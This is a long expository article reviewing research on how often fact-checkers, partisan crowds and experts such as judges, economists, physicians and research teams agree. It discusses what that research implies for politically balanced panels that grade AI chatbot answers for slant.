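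Eric Ostermeier reported on the website Smart Politics in 2011 that PolitiFact rated Republican statements false at three times the rate of Democratic ones. PolitiFact might have picked weaker claims from Republicans, judged Republicans more harshly, or correctly found that Republicans were wrong more often. A tally of ratings can't distinguish between these explanations.

Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) found a similar gap without professional fact-checkers. They studied Community Notes on X, where users write the corrections and a correction appears only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. Among the posts that users flagged as misleading, there were 2.3 times as many Republican posts as Democratic ones. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to fact-checkers' politics, though users still choose which posts to correct.

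Fact-checking organisations choose very different claims to check. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker on statements Donald Trump made during his first term. The Post tried to log all his false or misleading statements and recorded 30,573. PolitiFact picked statements that seemed significant and likely to spread, and checked 938. The Post's database lacked 116 (about 23 percent) of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Other organisations overlapped with PolitiFact much less. In a random sample of 100 of PolitiFact's checks, Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org had covered 21.

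Markowitz and colleagues then repeated the Post comparison for Joe Biden's first 100 days, to check whether the two organisations treated a Democrat differently. The Post's list lacked five of PolitiFact's 11 statements. The researchers took this as evidence against an ideological explanation, since the organisations had diverged over both presidents. But 11 statements are too few to show much, and overlap is a weak test of bias because two organisations could both concentrate on the same party's mistakes.

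### How often fact-checkers reach the same verdict

Studies of fact-checkers' verdicts have reached very different conclusions. In *Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (2015), Marietta, Barker and Bowser examined how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and The Washington Post handled disputes about whether the climate is changing, how much racism affects people's lives and what the national debt will lead to. They found substantial differences in the questions the sites asked and the answers they gave. The sites agreed about climate change but disagreed about the debt, and only PolitiFact took up racism. Marietta and colleagues concluded that these differences limit fact-checking's usefulness to citizens deciding which version of a disputed reality to believe.

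However, the comparison was between whole subjects rather than individual claims. One site could check how fast the debt has grown while another checks whether it will cause a crisis. The two might give readers different impressions without contradicting each other on any claim.

Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared how PolitiFact and the Post rated individual statements. Her paper, *Checking how fact-checkers check*, was published in 2018, but an early version had already drawn headlines saying that fact-checkers could not agree on what was true. According to Poynter (2017), a journalism institute's news site, that version covered 1,135 fact checks by PolitiFact and 240 by the Post, all of statements by candidates for president or vice president between January 2014 and the 2016 election. Only about 70 statements appeared in both sets.

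Lim converted both organisations' ratings to five-point scales. PolitiFact's original ratings run from "True" down to "False" and "Pants on Fire". The Post gives true claims a "Geppetto Checkmark" and others up to four Pinocchios, with more for worse claims. No statement received the best rating from one organisation and either of the two worst ratings from the other.

But Lim also divided each scale into accurate and inaccurate halves, and reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings". Poynter counted 15. In seven of the 15, the two ratings were adjacent but on either side of her dividing line, such as "Mostly False" from PolitiFact and Two Pinocchios from the Post. The other eight were at least two steps apart, so her dividing line doesn't explain all of the disagreement.

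Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) worked on a much larger scale in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used software to match similar claims across 11,639 Snopes articles and 10,710 PolitiFact articles from January 2016 to August 2022. Of the 749 Snopes claims with a match, 521 (69.6 percent) had the same rating from both organisations. They then checked the other 228 by hand to find out why the ratings differed.

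| Reason the ratings differed | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "miscaptioned" and "satire" | 98 |
| The two organisations focused on different parts of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but made different factual assertions | 57 |
| Snopes called the claim unproven and PolitiFact, checking at a different time, called it false | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

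The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which Ben Carson, later a member of Trump's cabinet, wrote that anyone caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. A later claim was that he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated the claim mostly true because it thought Carson meant immigrants. PolitiFact rated it mostly false because "anyone" could include any American.

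Lee and colleagues conclude that the two organisations agree to a high degree. But the figure of one contradiction in 749 claims overstates their agreement, because the 59 differences in focus include some disagreements in judgment. For example, both organisations checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated it false because salaries had not changed since 2009. PolitiFact knew this but rated the claim mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up.

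A fairer calculation would leave out the 57 mismatched claims and the 13 that differed because of timing, and count the 98 differences in categories as agreement. The two organisations would then agree on 619 of 679 claims, or about 91 percent. This figure may be slightly high because Lee and colleagues read only the disagreements by hand, so mismatched claims that happened to get the same rating still count as agreement.

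The verdicts also weren't fully independent. When PolitiFact checked a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, it cited the article Snopes had published three days earlier.

### What happens to the middle of the scale

The studies differ partly because Lim's sample consisted of candidates' statements, which are often carefully worded to be defensible, while Snopes spends much of its time on rumours. They also treat the middle of the scale differently. Suppose PolitiFact rates a claim "Half True" and another organisation, using the same scale, rates it "Mostly False":

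| How the researcher compares the ratings | Result for this claim |
|---|---|
| Distance on a five-point scale | One step apart |
| Two halves, as in Lim's early version | Opposite verdicts |
| "True" with "Mostly True" and "False" with "Mostly False", leaving the middle separate, as Lee and colleagues did | Disagreement, which the researchers then review by hand |
| Any degree of inaccuracy counts as inaccurate | Agreement |

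Michelle Amazeen, who studies mass communication, applied the last rule to television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns and found much more agreement than Lim did. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers advertisements from the same two elections and reports 95 to 100 percent agreement for every combination of PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and the Post. Amazeen told Poynter that she combined the degrees of inaccuracy because One Pinocchio did not consistently match "Mostly True".

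Her rule is reasonable for testing whether organisations ever contradict each other outright, but it guarantees high agreement if they mostly check claims they already suspect are false. The percentages therefore need a correction for chance agreement, such as kappa.

Markowitz and colleagues kept the degrees of falsehood separate when they compared 109 of Trump's statements that both the Post and PolitiFact had rated. The correlation between the Post's Pinocchios and PolitiFact's ratings was 0.45, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell perfectly together. The two organisations agreed almost completely about statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but statements it rated "Half True" received a seemingly random mix of Pinocchios.

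One of these was Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received a personal award for donating land in New York State. The Post's database also had no statements with fewer than two Pinocchios, and leaving out part of a scale tends to lower a correlation.

Markowitz and colleagues found almost no conflict on the simpler question of whether a statement was true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, the Post's database listed only one as false or misleading. The database included only statements the Post had found false or misleading, so it could not show cases where the Post found a statement true and PolitiFact did not.

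Graders are easier to compare when they rate the same material on the same scale. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research 207 news articles, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Facebook supplied the articles, choosing many because its software predicted they were misleading. The fact-checkers rated each article on seven questions about accuracy, and the researchers averaged these ratings. The fact-checkers also labelled each article true, misleading or false, or said they could not tell.

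All three chose the same label for 49.3 percent of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42 percent, and all three differed on 8.7 percent. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.38 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders. Their average accuracy ratings correlated at 0.62 overall, 0.56 for political articles and 0.69 for the rest.

The fact-checkers had first discussed their disagreements on a trial set of 20 articles, which the researchers attributed to reasoned differences rather than carelessness. A different group of four professional journalists rated the same 207 articles, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with one another.

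So fact-checkers can disagree quite often even when the claims and the scale are chosen for them. Their ratings correlated less on political articles, perhaps because their politics affected how they rated, or perhaps because those articles are harder to classify. Allen and colleagues did not sort the verdicts by the fact-checkers' politics.

### Does agreement show that fact-checkers are right?

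The political scientists Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, raise a more basic objection to fact-checking. They argue that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They think these practices rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to genuine political debate. On that assumption, a politician who reads the evidence differently appears to be lying.

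The claim that voter ID laws have stopped fraud and will raise confidence in elections has two parts. A fact-checker could find that the first is exaggerated and that nobody can yet test the second. Rating the whole claim "Half True" would hide both findings. A single grade for a chatbot's paragraph has the same drawback.

Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had also made a selection error, by taking examples from outlets that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and that they gave no numbers to support some of their criticisms. She reported that fact-checkers were highly consistent with one another and argued that fact-checking is worth keeping as long as politicians unambiguously deceive people.

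Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with each other. He also thought Amazeen had overlooked the difference between facts anyone can verify and contestable claims about the future or the causes of social and economic problems.

Uscinski is right that agreement can't rule out a shared bias, but his argument doesn't show that fact-checkers have one. Markowitz and colleagues tried a small outside check. Without using published fact checks, four of them independently researched ten statements that PolitiFact and the Post had both checked. All four agreed on eight statements, and three agreed on the other two. They say the results matched the published verdicts. But the four academics may share a political outlook with journalists, so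 a shared bias could explain this match too.

Amazeen's defence works best for plain falsehoods, while Uscinski and Butler's criticism applies mainly to predictions, causal claims and statements that mix several facts. AEI, a conservative think tank in Washington, wants fact-checkers to rule only on claims that someone can test objectively, and to stop treating the opinion of some experts as established fact when other experts disagree. Fact-checkers can follow this advice by skipping a claim, but a panel grading AI answers usually can't, because users ask chatbots what causes crime or what a tariff will do, and the panel has to grade whatever the chatbot says.

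None of these studies shows whether conservative and liberal fact-checkers give different verdicts on the same claims. To find out, researchers would have to recruit fact-checkers of known politics, give them all the same set of claims from both parties, and see whether their disagreements depended on the speaker's party.

### Crowds with equal numbers from each party

Researchers have tried using crowds instead of fact-checkers partly because many Americans think fact-checkers are biased. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all Americans held this view. A crowd with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans is harder to accuse of favouring one side, and researchers can recruit it cheaply.

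The researchers paid 1,128 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate the same 207 articles that their fact-checkers had researched. Each person rated 20 articles based on the headline and the opening sentence or so, and half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. A rating took about 36 seconds. The researchers then averaged the ratings from politically balanced groups of various sizes and compared these averages with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings.

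When raters could see the publisher's name, the average rating from eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' ratings, not significantly different from the 0.62 between one fact-checker and another. With 22 people, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small balanced crowd can match fact-checkers' performance, at a cost of about 90 cents per article for ten ratings.

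But the main comparison gives the crowd an advantage. It sets the crowd against the average of three fact-checkers, while the figure of 0.62 is for one fact-checker against another. An average is less noisy than its parts, so it is easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with each other, her correlation with their average would be:

0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

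That is higher than the crowd's 0.66. The correlation for the average of the four journalists was higher still, at 0.81. The crowd's result is impressive for people who read one headline for half a minute, but it doesn't show that they are as good as professionals.

The crowd also did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues tested how often a crowd of 26 people would give an article the fact-checkers had labelled true a higher average rating than one they had not. With the publisher shown, the crowd did so 86 percent of the time across all articles. Depending on whether the crowd saw the publisher, the figure was 90 to 92 percent where the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 to 78 percent where they were not. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since a crowd can't reliably predict a two-to-one verdict that three other fact-checkers might have reversed.

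### How party affected the ratings

Democrats' ratings were significantly closer to the fact-checkers' than Republicans' were, even on nonpolitical articles, so party loyalty on particular issues can't be the whole explanation. Republicans may have been worse at spotting inaccurate headlines, or the fact-checkers may have shared some of the Democrats' assumptions about which headlines and publishers to believe. The study can't separate these explanations because it uses the fact-checkers as the standard for accuracy. Its participants also weren't a nationally representative sample.

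In both parties, people who knew more about politics agreed more with the fact-checkers, as did people who did better on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. This counts against the theory that people use their reasoning skills mainly to defend their party's position, at least for quick judgments about headlines.

Replacing the balanced crowd with 26 Democrats did not significantly improve agreement with the fact-checkers. Averaging ratings from both parties can remove much of the partisan error if the parties err in opposite directions. For instance, if Democrats rate an article one point too low and Republicans rate it one point too high, a balanced average will be correct. Averaging doesn't help when both parties make the same mistake, and when only one party is wrong, the average can be less accurate than the other party's ratings alone.

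*Moderating with the Mob*, by William Godel, Zeve Sanderson and colleagues (2021), reports less encouraging results. The researchers had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluate 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, collecting 12,883 ratings from the public. Neither simple ways of combining the public's ratings nor machine-learning models trained on them performed as well as the professionals. The crowds did best when the researchers included only people with high political knowledge.

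Timing may explain part of the difference between the two studies. Allen and colleagues' participants rated articles at least several weeks after Facebook had selected them, whereas Godel and colleagues asked about stories that few people had yet had time to investigate. People who grade a chatbot's answers about today's news face the second, harder task. The studies also differ in that Godel and colleagues compared their crowds' performance with that of professional fact-checkers, rather than testing only whether the two groups' ratings were correlated.

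### When people choose what to rate

Researchers chose which articles people saw in both of those studies, and Allen and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to systems where users choose for themselves. Jennifer Allen, Cameron Martel and David Rand tested this in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other* (2022), using data from Birdwatch, the Twitter pilot that later became Community Notes. Birdwatch users could write notes saying whether a tweet was misleading and rate whether others' notes were helpful.

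Users were more likely to write negative notes about tweets from the other party's supporters and to rate notes by those supporters as unhelpful. Users' partisanship predicted these judgments far better than the content of the tweets or notes did. This is much clearer evidence of a partisan split than the fact-checking studies provide.

The two findings concern different steps, writing notes and rating them. Someone who writes notes only about the other party's false tweets may be right every time, so the pattern in the notes could come entirely from which tweets people chose to write about. The helpfulness ratings are closer to a verdict, since users are judging notes that someone else wrote. But users also chose which notes to rate, and a Democrat may look up Republicans' notes mainly to object to them. Partisans may also be highly motivated to find the other side's real mistakes, and Allen,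 Martel and Rand did not conclude that Birdwatch was ineffective at finding misleading tweets.

A company that invites users to report biased chatbot answers should expect the same problem. If most complaints about left-wing bias come from conservatives, the number of these complaints will depend on how many conservatives use the product and how keen they are to complain. The company can avoid this by having raters from both parties grade each answer in a random sample.

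### Americans of both parties rating AI answers

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andy Hall assigned answers from 24 models on 30 political topics to 10,007 Americans for *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the study from which the Washington Post later took its questions. The respondents made 180,126 assessments of which way the answers leaned, an average of 18 each. They did not have to establish whether the answers were accurate.

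Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on the direction of the models' slant, but Republicans perceived it as stronger. On 18 of the 30 topics, respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies in the study, while Democrats perceived one in the models of seven.

Democrats agreed with Republicans on the direction of the slant, which is better evidence of a lean than the Republicans' ratings alone would be. If respondents had called an answer slanted whenever they disagreed with it, Democrats should have seen many of these answers as neutral and any right-leaning ones as slanted. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, and they consider it unlikely that respondents mistook plain facts for partisanship. They caution, however, that perceived slant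 is only one way to evaluate a political answer.

They also instructed the models to answer neutrally. Respondents then saw the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Respondents from either party can tell a developer that an answer leans left, but the two parties may disagree about how much correction is enough.

A difference in degree can decide whether a model passes. In this invented example, negative scores mean raters see a left-leaning slant, and a model fails if it scores below −0.25.

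| | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| Model B | −0.10 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Model C | 0.00 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

Democrats and Republicans rank the three models in the same order, and neither group sees any of them as leaning right. All three models pass if only Democrats rate them, A and B fail if only Republicans do, and only A fails if equal numbers from each party do.

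## Does expertise remove partisan disagreement?

Ordinary Democrats and Republicans mostly agree about which way an AI answer leans, but not about how far. Experts may disagree less. Training gives members of a profession shared habits of judgment, such as checking what a statute says or how a study chose its sample, and these habits could leave less room for politics. But training could also help people defend what they already believe, since someone who knows statistics can find a flaw in almost any study she dislikes.

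Researchers have tested these ideas on judges, economists, physicians and social scientists, but not by asking them to grade AI answers. The results suggest experts set politics aside fairly well when their profession has an established method for the task, and less well when the task depends on values. Researchers still dispute whether politics also affects which method an expert chooses.

### Judges reading a statute

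The best evidence that training keeps politics from influencing judgment comes from law. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*, recruited 253 sitting judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They measured whether people preferred hierarchy or equality, and individualism or community, rather than asking about party. Judges with different values disagreed about climate change and marijuana legalisation, as members of the public did.

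Everyone then decided how a law applied to a set of facts. In one problem, they had to decide whether people who left reusable water containers in the desert had broken a law against littering. In one version the water was for migrants crossing the border illegally, and in the other it was for workers building a border fence. The law and the conduct were the same, so someone who considered only the law should have decided both versions alike.

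Another problem concerned a police officer who may have broken a law on disclosing information by alerting a family-counselling centre. Kahan and colleagues report that when the centre was pro-choice, the public's answers hardly depended on their values, with 52 percent of egalitarian individualists and 53 percent of hierarchical communitarians finding a violation. When the centre opposed abortion, the two groups diverged, and 60 percent of the egalitarian individualists found a violation.

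Neither the judges' nor the lawyers' answers to these problems followed their values. The law students' answers did, though only modestly less than the public's. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this kind of bias, but only in legal reasoning. The students' results suggest that a year or two of law school isn't enough to provide that protection.

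However, the study compared different people at one point in time. Lawyers who find it easy to set their politics aside may be more likely to become judges, so the result may reflect who becomes a judge more than what judges learn. A sample of 253 judges could also miss a small effect. In real appeals, where the law is often less clear, American judges' votes differ in some fields of law depending on the party of the president who appointed them.

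The judges agreed about statutes but disagreed about climate change, and both results matter equally for a panel grading AI answers. An election lawyer may be even-handed about a chatbot's summary of a court ruling on voter ID, but react much as a layperson would to the next sentence, about how many people the law keeps from voting.

### What economists say and how they respond to names

The University of Chicago's business school regularly asks a panel of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. In *Views among Economists*, Gordon and Dahl (2013) analysed the answers and found broad consensus, particularly on questions with a large research literature, and no division into liberal and conservative camps. The remaining differences were unrelated to the panel members' observable characteristics, except that men were slightly more likely to express an opinion.

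This is encouraging for expert panels, but the economists had an easier task than someone grading a chatbot. They responded to short statements and did not have to judge whether a paragraph on the minimum wage treated each side fairly. They also came from a few leading American universities, so they may share assumptions as well as evidence. A panel of about 40 people is too small to reveal a modest link between members' politics and their answers.

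Economists look less detached in an experiment by Javdani and Chang (2019). *Who Said or What Said?* asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. Each statement came at random with a mainstream economist's name, the name of someone outside the mainstream, or no name. Economists agreed less with the same statement when the mainstream name was replaced or removed, although 82 percent of them said that people should judge a statement only by its content.

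Javdani and Chang's results suggest that reasonable deference doesn't fully explain why economists relied on names. A respected economist's endorsement is some evidence that a claim is true, so relying on it can be reasonable. If that were the only reason, specialists in the subject should have relied on the name less than other economists did, and removing it should have made people less confident, but the study found neither. The size of the effect also differed substantially with the economists' politics, which fits bias better than reasonable deference. A grader who sees that an answer came from Grok, or that it cites Fox News, receives the same kind of cue.

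The research a panel relies on can also reflect researchers' politics. In *Political Language in Economics* (2024), Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu used software to predict economists' political behaviour from phrases in their academic articles. The predictions worked for economists whose articles were not used to train the software. Economists on the left and right tended to work in different fields, but their language differed even when estimating the same quantity. Their estimates also tended to support policies that matched their predicted politics.

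These findings are compatible with Gordon and Dahl's. An economist can accurately report what her profession thinks about rent control and still write papers that reveal her politics. A panel that grades answers against the published literature therefore reproduces any political lean in that literature, even if every member grades fairly.

### Physicians with the same training and similar patients

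Hersh and Goldenberg (2016), in *Democratic and Republican physicians provide different care on politicized health issues*, matched the records of more than 20,000 American primary care physicians with voter registrations. They then gave a sample of Democrats and Republicans nine short descriptions of patients, three of which involved politicised subjects (marijuana, abortion and the storage of guns at home). The physicians rated how serious each problem was and how likely they would be to respond in various ways.

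Democrats and Republicans differed substantially on the three politicised cases but not on the other six. Democrats worried more about guns, and Republicans more about drug use and abortion. They also differed in the treatment they said they would offer. Hersh told Infectious Disease News (2016) that he and Goldenberg had expected a difference but were "a bit surprised how strong the results were".

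Physicians might differ by party simply because they treat different patients, so Hersh and Goldenberg recruited many Democrats and Republicans who worked in the same practices. They also accounted for age, sex and religiosity, which differ between the parties too. The comparison still can't prove that party caused the difference, because people may choose a party for the same reasons that they worry about guns.

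Rating how serious a written case is is fairly similar to grading an answer with a rubric. Physicians who grade a chatbot's medical advice might therefore agree on most questions and divide by party on a few. A single agreement figure for all the questions would hide that split.

### Reviewers grading the same study with different conclusions

Like expert panels that grade AI answers, academic peer reviewers read a text and grade its quality. *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) describes two experiments that tested whether a study's conclusion affects its grade.

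In a study published in 1975, Abramowitz and colleagues sent psychologists a manuscript about students who had occupied a campus building. Half the reviewers read that these activists had higher well-being than other students, and half read that they had lower. The manuscripts were otherwise identical, but left-leaning psychologists rated the version favorable to the activists significantly higher.

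In 2022, Finseraas and colleagues ran a similar test with Norwegian researchers, using an invented study of relations between majorities and minorities. Researchers who read a version with left-liberal implications rated its design higher than those who read the other version, although the design was the same in both. The researchers showed no comparable preference when the study's topic was not politicised.

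An evaluator could run this test on a panel that grades AI answers by taking an answer on voter ID laws, writing a second version that reverses the conclusion but keeps the sources and caveats, and giving each grader one version at random. If Democratic graders scored the sourcing higher when the answer criticised the laws, their view of the conclusion would be affecting their sourcing grades.

### One dataset and 1,253 estimates

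Experts sometimes have to choose a method before they can reach a verdict. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), 161 researchers in 73 teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Of these researchers, 83 percent had taught data analysis, and 70 percent had published on the topic or on a relevant method.

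The teams first reproduced an earlier study of 17 European countries, which had found no effect. They then extended it however they thought best, using five waves of an international survey and several measures of immigration. Of their estimates, 25 percent were negative and statistically significant, 17 percent were positive and significant, and 58 percent were not significant. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results. More than 95 percent of the variation in the results remained unexplained even after Breznau and colleagues recorded every decision they could identify.

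Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) argued in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* that these figures exaggerated the disagreement. In a survey with tens of thousands of respondents, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant. They calculated that 90 percent of the estimates lay within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, less than a fifth of the conventional threshold for a "small" effect. Most teams had found effects close to zero and differed mainly over whether those effects were statistically significant.

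Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, added that the teams had not really tested one hypothesis, because they could choose among six measures of support for social policy, from pensions to housing, and four measures of immigration. Much of the variation was also between estimates by the same team. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to imitate a common situation in which researchers receive a hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it.

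The teams' written conclusions did differ. Replying to Mathur and colleagues, Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke (2023) agreed that effect sizes deserved more attention, but pointed out that 28.5 percent of the teams' conclusions had supported the hypothesis despite the small effects. Readers of a chatbot's answer usually see this kind of conclusion rather than an effect size.

### How the same data can support two conclusions

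Borjas and Breznau reexamined this experiment to see whether the researchers' politics influenced their results. They had 1,253 estimates from 71 teams, with 158 researchers in total. Before the analysis, each researcher had said how immigration laws should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Borjas and Breznau classed 31 teams as pro-immigration because more than half their members chose 5 or 6, and nine as anti-immigration because at least one member chose 1 or 2. They classed the other 31 as moderate.

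On average, pro-immigration teams found that immigration slightly increased support for social programmes, and anti-immigration teams found that it slightly reduced it. The raw averages differed by 0.033. After adjusting for the teams' disciplines, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau estimated a gap of 0.085. On their scale, this means that the two kinds of team would differ by 8.5 points in their estimates of how much public support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

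They traced much of the gap to combinations of five choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Attitudes to government programmes | Combine jobs, health and others into one score, or analyse them separately |
| Immigration | Count everyone born abroad, or count net arrivals each year |
| Statistical model | Use a multilevel model for countries and years, or a simpler one |
| Countries | Include all those in the survey, or a selection |
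| Survey wave of 2016 | Include it, or leave it out |

A country where many immigrants arrived decades ago but few arrive now would count as high-immigration if a team measured the number of people born abroad, and as low-immigration if the team measured yearly arrivals. If its citizens strongly support public healthcare but not government job guarantees, one team could report that immigration goes with weak support for job guarantees, and another that low immigration goes with strong support for healthcare. Neither team would have made an error, but a newspaper could use the first result to argue that immigration undermines the welfare state and the second to argue that the welfare state is popular regardless.

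The teams used 58 combinations of the five choices. Only anti-immigration teams used the combinations that gave the most negative results, and only pro-immigration teams used those that gave the most positive ones. Borjas and Breznau calculated the average result for each combination and found that the choices accounted for 68 percent of the gap between the two kinds of team, or 54 percent with a different measure of the teams' views. These percentages are probably too high, because the averages include the teams' own results and there were 58 combinations for only 71 teams. If only one team used a combination, the average is that team's result, so the combination appears to explain that result completely.

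Breznau's two papers reached different conclusions partly because the 2022 analysis controlled for the researchers' choices of method and the 2026 analysis did not. Controlling for method in effect compares teams that made the same choices. If researchers' views affect results through the choice of method, this comparison will miss even a large effect, which the 2026 analysis could detect.

### What the critics found

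Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but attributed the result to a coding error. The original analysis compared teams within categories of discipline. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, four teams were each alone in their category, so there was no other team to compare them with and their 80 data points added nothing to the estimate. Auspurg and Brüderl say that these data contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and that the effect was no longer significant once they recoded the disciplines to include them.

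Auspurg and Brüderl also object that Borjas and Breznau changed the outcome measure and the weighting that Breznau had used in 2022. With the earlier measure and weighting, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. According to the blog post, Auspurg and Brüderl estimated 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

The link was weak in the raw data and became strong only after adjusting for discipline. Such an adjustment can reveal a real effect. If economists tend to use methods that give negative results and are also more favourable to immigration than sociologists, the effect could be hidden until economists are compared only with each other. But Auspurg and Brüderl say that Borjas and Breznau did not explain why disciplines should hide the effect, and an unexplained pattern like this may mean that the model is wrong.

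Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, said that the claim of a coding error was false and that nothing in the critique required a correction. In another version of the reply, they noted that Auspurg and Brüderl had rechecked more than ten studies and found none robust, and suggested that the critics might be biased themselves. But critics may choose studies they already doubt, and their record is little evidence of whether four teams belonged in this analysis.

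Both sides can cite many models. Borjas and Breznau had reported an effect in 88 percent of 883 specifications, using a 10 percent significance threshold, which is looser than usual. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mocked them for loosening it to 20 percent in their reply. The same post accepts that an estimate that misses the usual threshold is still some evidence of an effect's direction, provided nobody selected it for pointing that way, but each side in this dispute suspects the other of such selection.

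Even without the dispute, the evidence for a political effect would be modest. Only nine teams counted as anti-immigration, researchers' views were not randomly assigned, and Borjas and Breznau call their own analysis exploratory. A reader commenting on the blog post also pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so a pro-immigration researcher wouldn't necessarily want to find that it strengthens support.

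The experiment therefore provides much stronger evidence that qualified people choose different methods than that politics guides their choices. On an AI grading panel, even graders who share the same politics may disagree about whether a chatbot has described the evidence fairly, because they trust different kinds of study.

Four or five other participants also reviewed each research design anonymously, using a description that left out its results. Designs by moderate teams had the highest average score, 0.35, followed by anti-immigration teams at 0.03 and pro-immigration teams at −0.33. Borjas and Breznau suggest that reviewers may have been rewarding conventional methods, which are not necessarily the most accurate. An expert panel might likewise mark down an AI answer for using an unusual but sound argument.

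Borjas and Breznau say that because they assigned designs to reviewers at random, the reviewers' politics can't explain the scores. Random assignment prevents sympathetic reviewers from choosing a team's design, but it can't remove a preference that most reviewers share. A shared preference for pro-immigration designs is unlikely to explain the scores, though, since those designs scored lowest.

### Where a panel should expect politics to show

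Of three possible triggers for partisan disagreement among experts, these studies best support values. The same physicians agreed on six cases but divided by party on three others, and Finseraas and colleagues found a preference only on the politicised topic. The evidence for discretion in method depends largely on the disputed immigration result, although Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu's findings also support it.

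A grader's politics should also affect her grades more when the evidence is weak, because she has less to contradict her first impression. The economists Gordon and Dahl studied agreed most on questions with a large research literature. But their disagreements on other questions did not follow political lines, so this finding shows only that experts disagree more when they have less research to go on.

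An evaluator could use these findings to guess in advance which parts of a rubric will divide a panel. For an answer about voter ID laws, the guesses might be:

| Question for the grader | Likely source of disagreement | Expected partisan split |
|---|---|---|
| Does the answer correctly list the documents a voter can show? | Little, because the statute lists them | Small |
| Does it describe the effect on turnout correctly? | Studies use different elections and comparison states, and a grader must decide which to trust | Uncertain |
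| Does it give public confidence in elections enough weight? | How much the grader thinks confidence matters when fraud is rare | Large |

Panel members would need to grade real answers to test these predictions. The turnout question is the hardest to predict because a Democrat and a Republican trained in the same methods might agree with each other and disagree with a colleague from another field.

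### What a panel looks like if nobody adjusts it

A panel recruited by expertise alone is likely to reflect the politics of its profession. Langbert, Quain and Klein (2016), in *Faculty Voter Registration in Economics, History, Journalism, Law, and Psychology*, looked up the voter registration of 7,243 professors at 40 leading American universities. They found 3,623 registered Democrats and 314 registered Republicans, or 11.5 Democrats for each Republican. The ratio varied widely between fields. The last column below gives the chance that five professors, drawn at random from those registered with either party, would include no Republican.

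| Field | Democrats per Republican | Chance of no Republican among five |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 4.5 | 37% |
| Law | 8.6 | 58% |
| Psychology | 17.4 | 76% |
| Journalism and communications | 20.0 | 78% |
| History | 33.5 | 86% |

The ratios don't show how nearly half of the professors vote, because those professors were independents, belonged to another party or did not appear in the records. The data are also a decade old and cover only elite universities. An organiser who recruits from think tanks, companies or former government officials, as Forum AI partly does, can find many more Republicans.

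Working journalists lean the same way, but far more of them are independents. In a 2022 survey by Lars Willnat, David Weaver and Cleve Wilhoit, about 36 percent of American journalists identified as Democrats, 3 percent as Republicans and 52 percent as independents.

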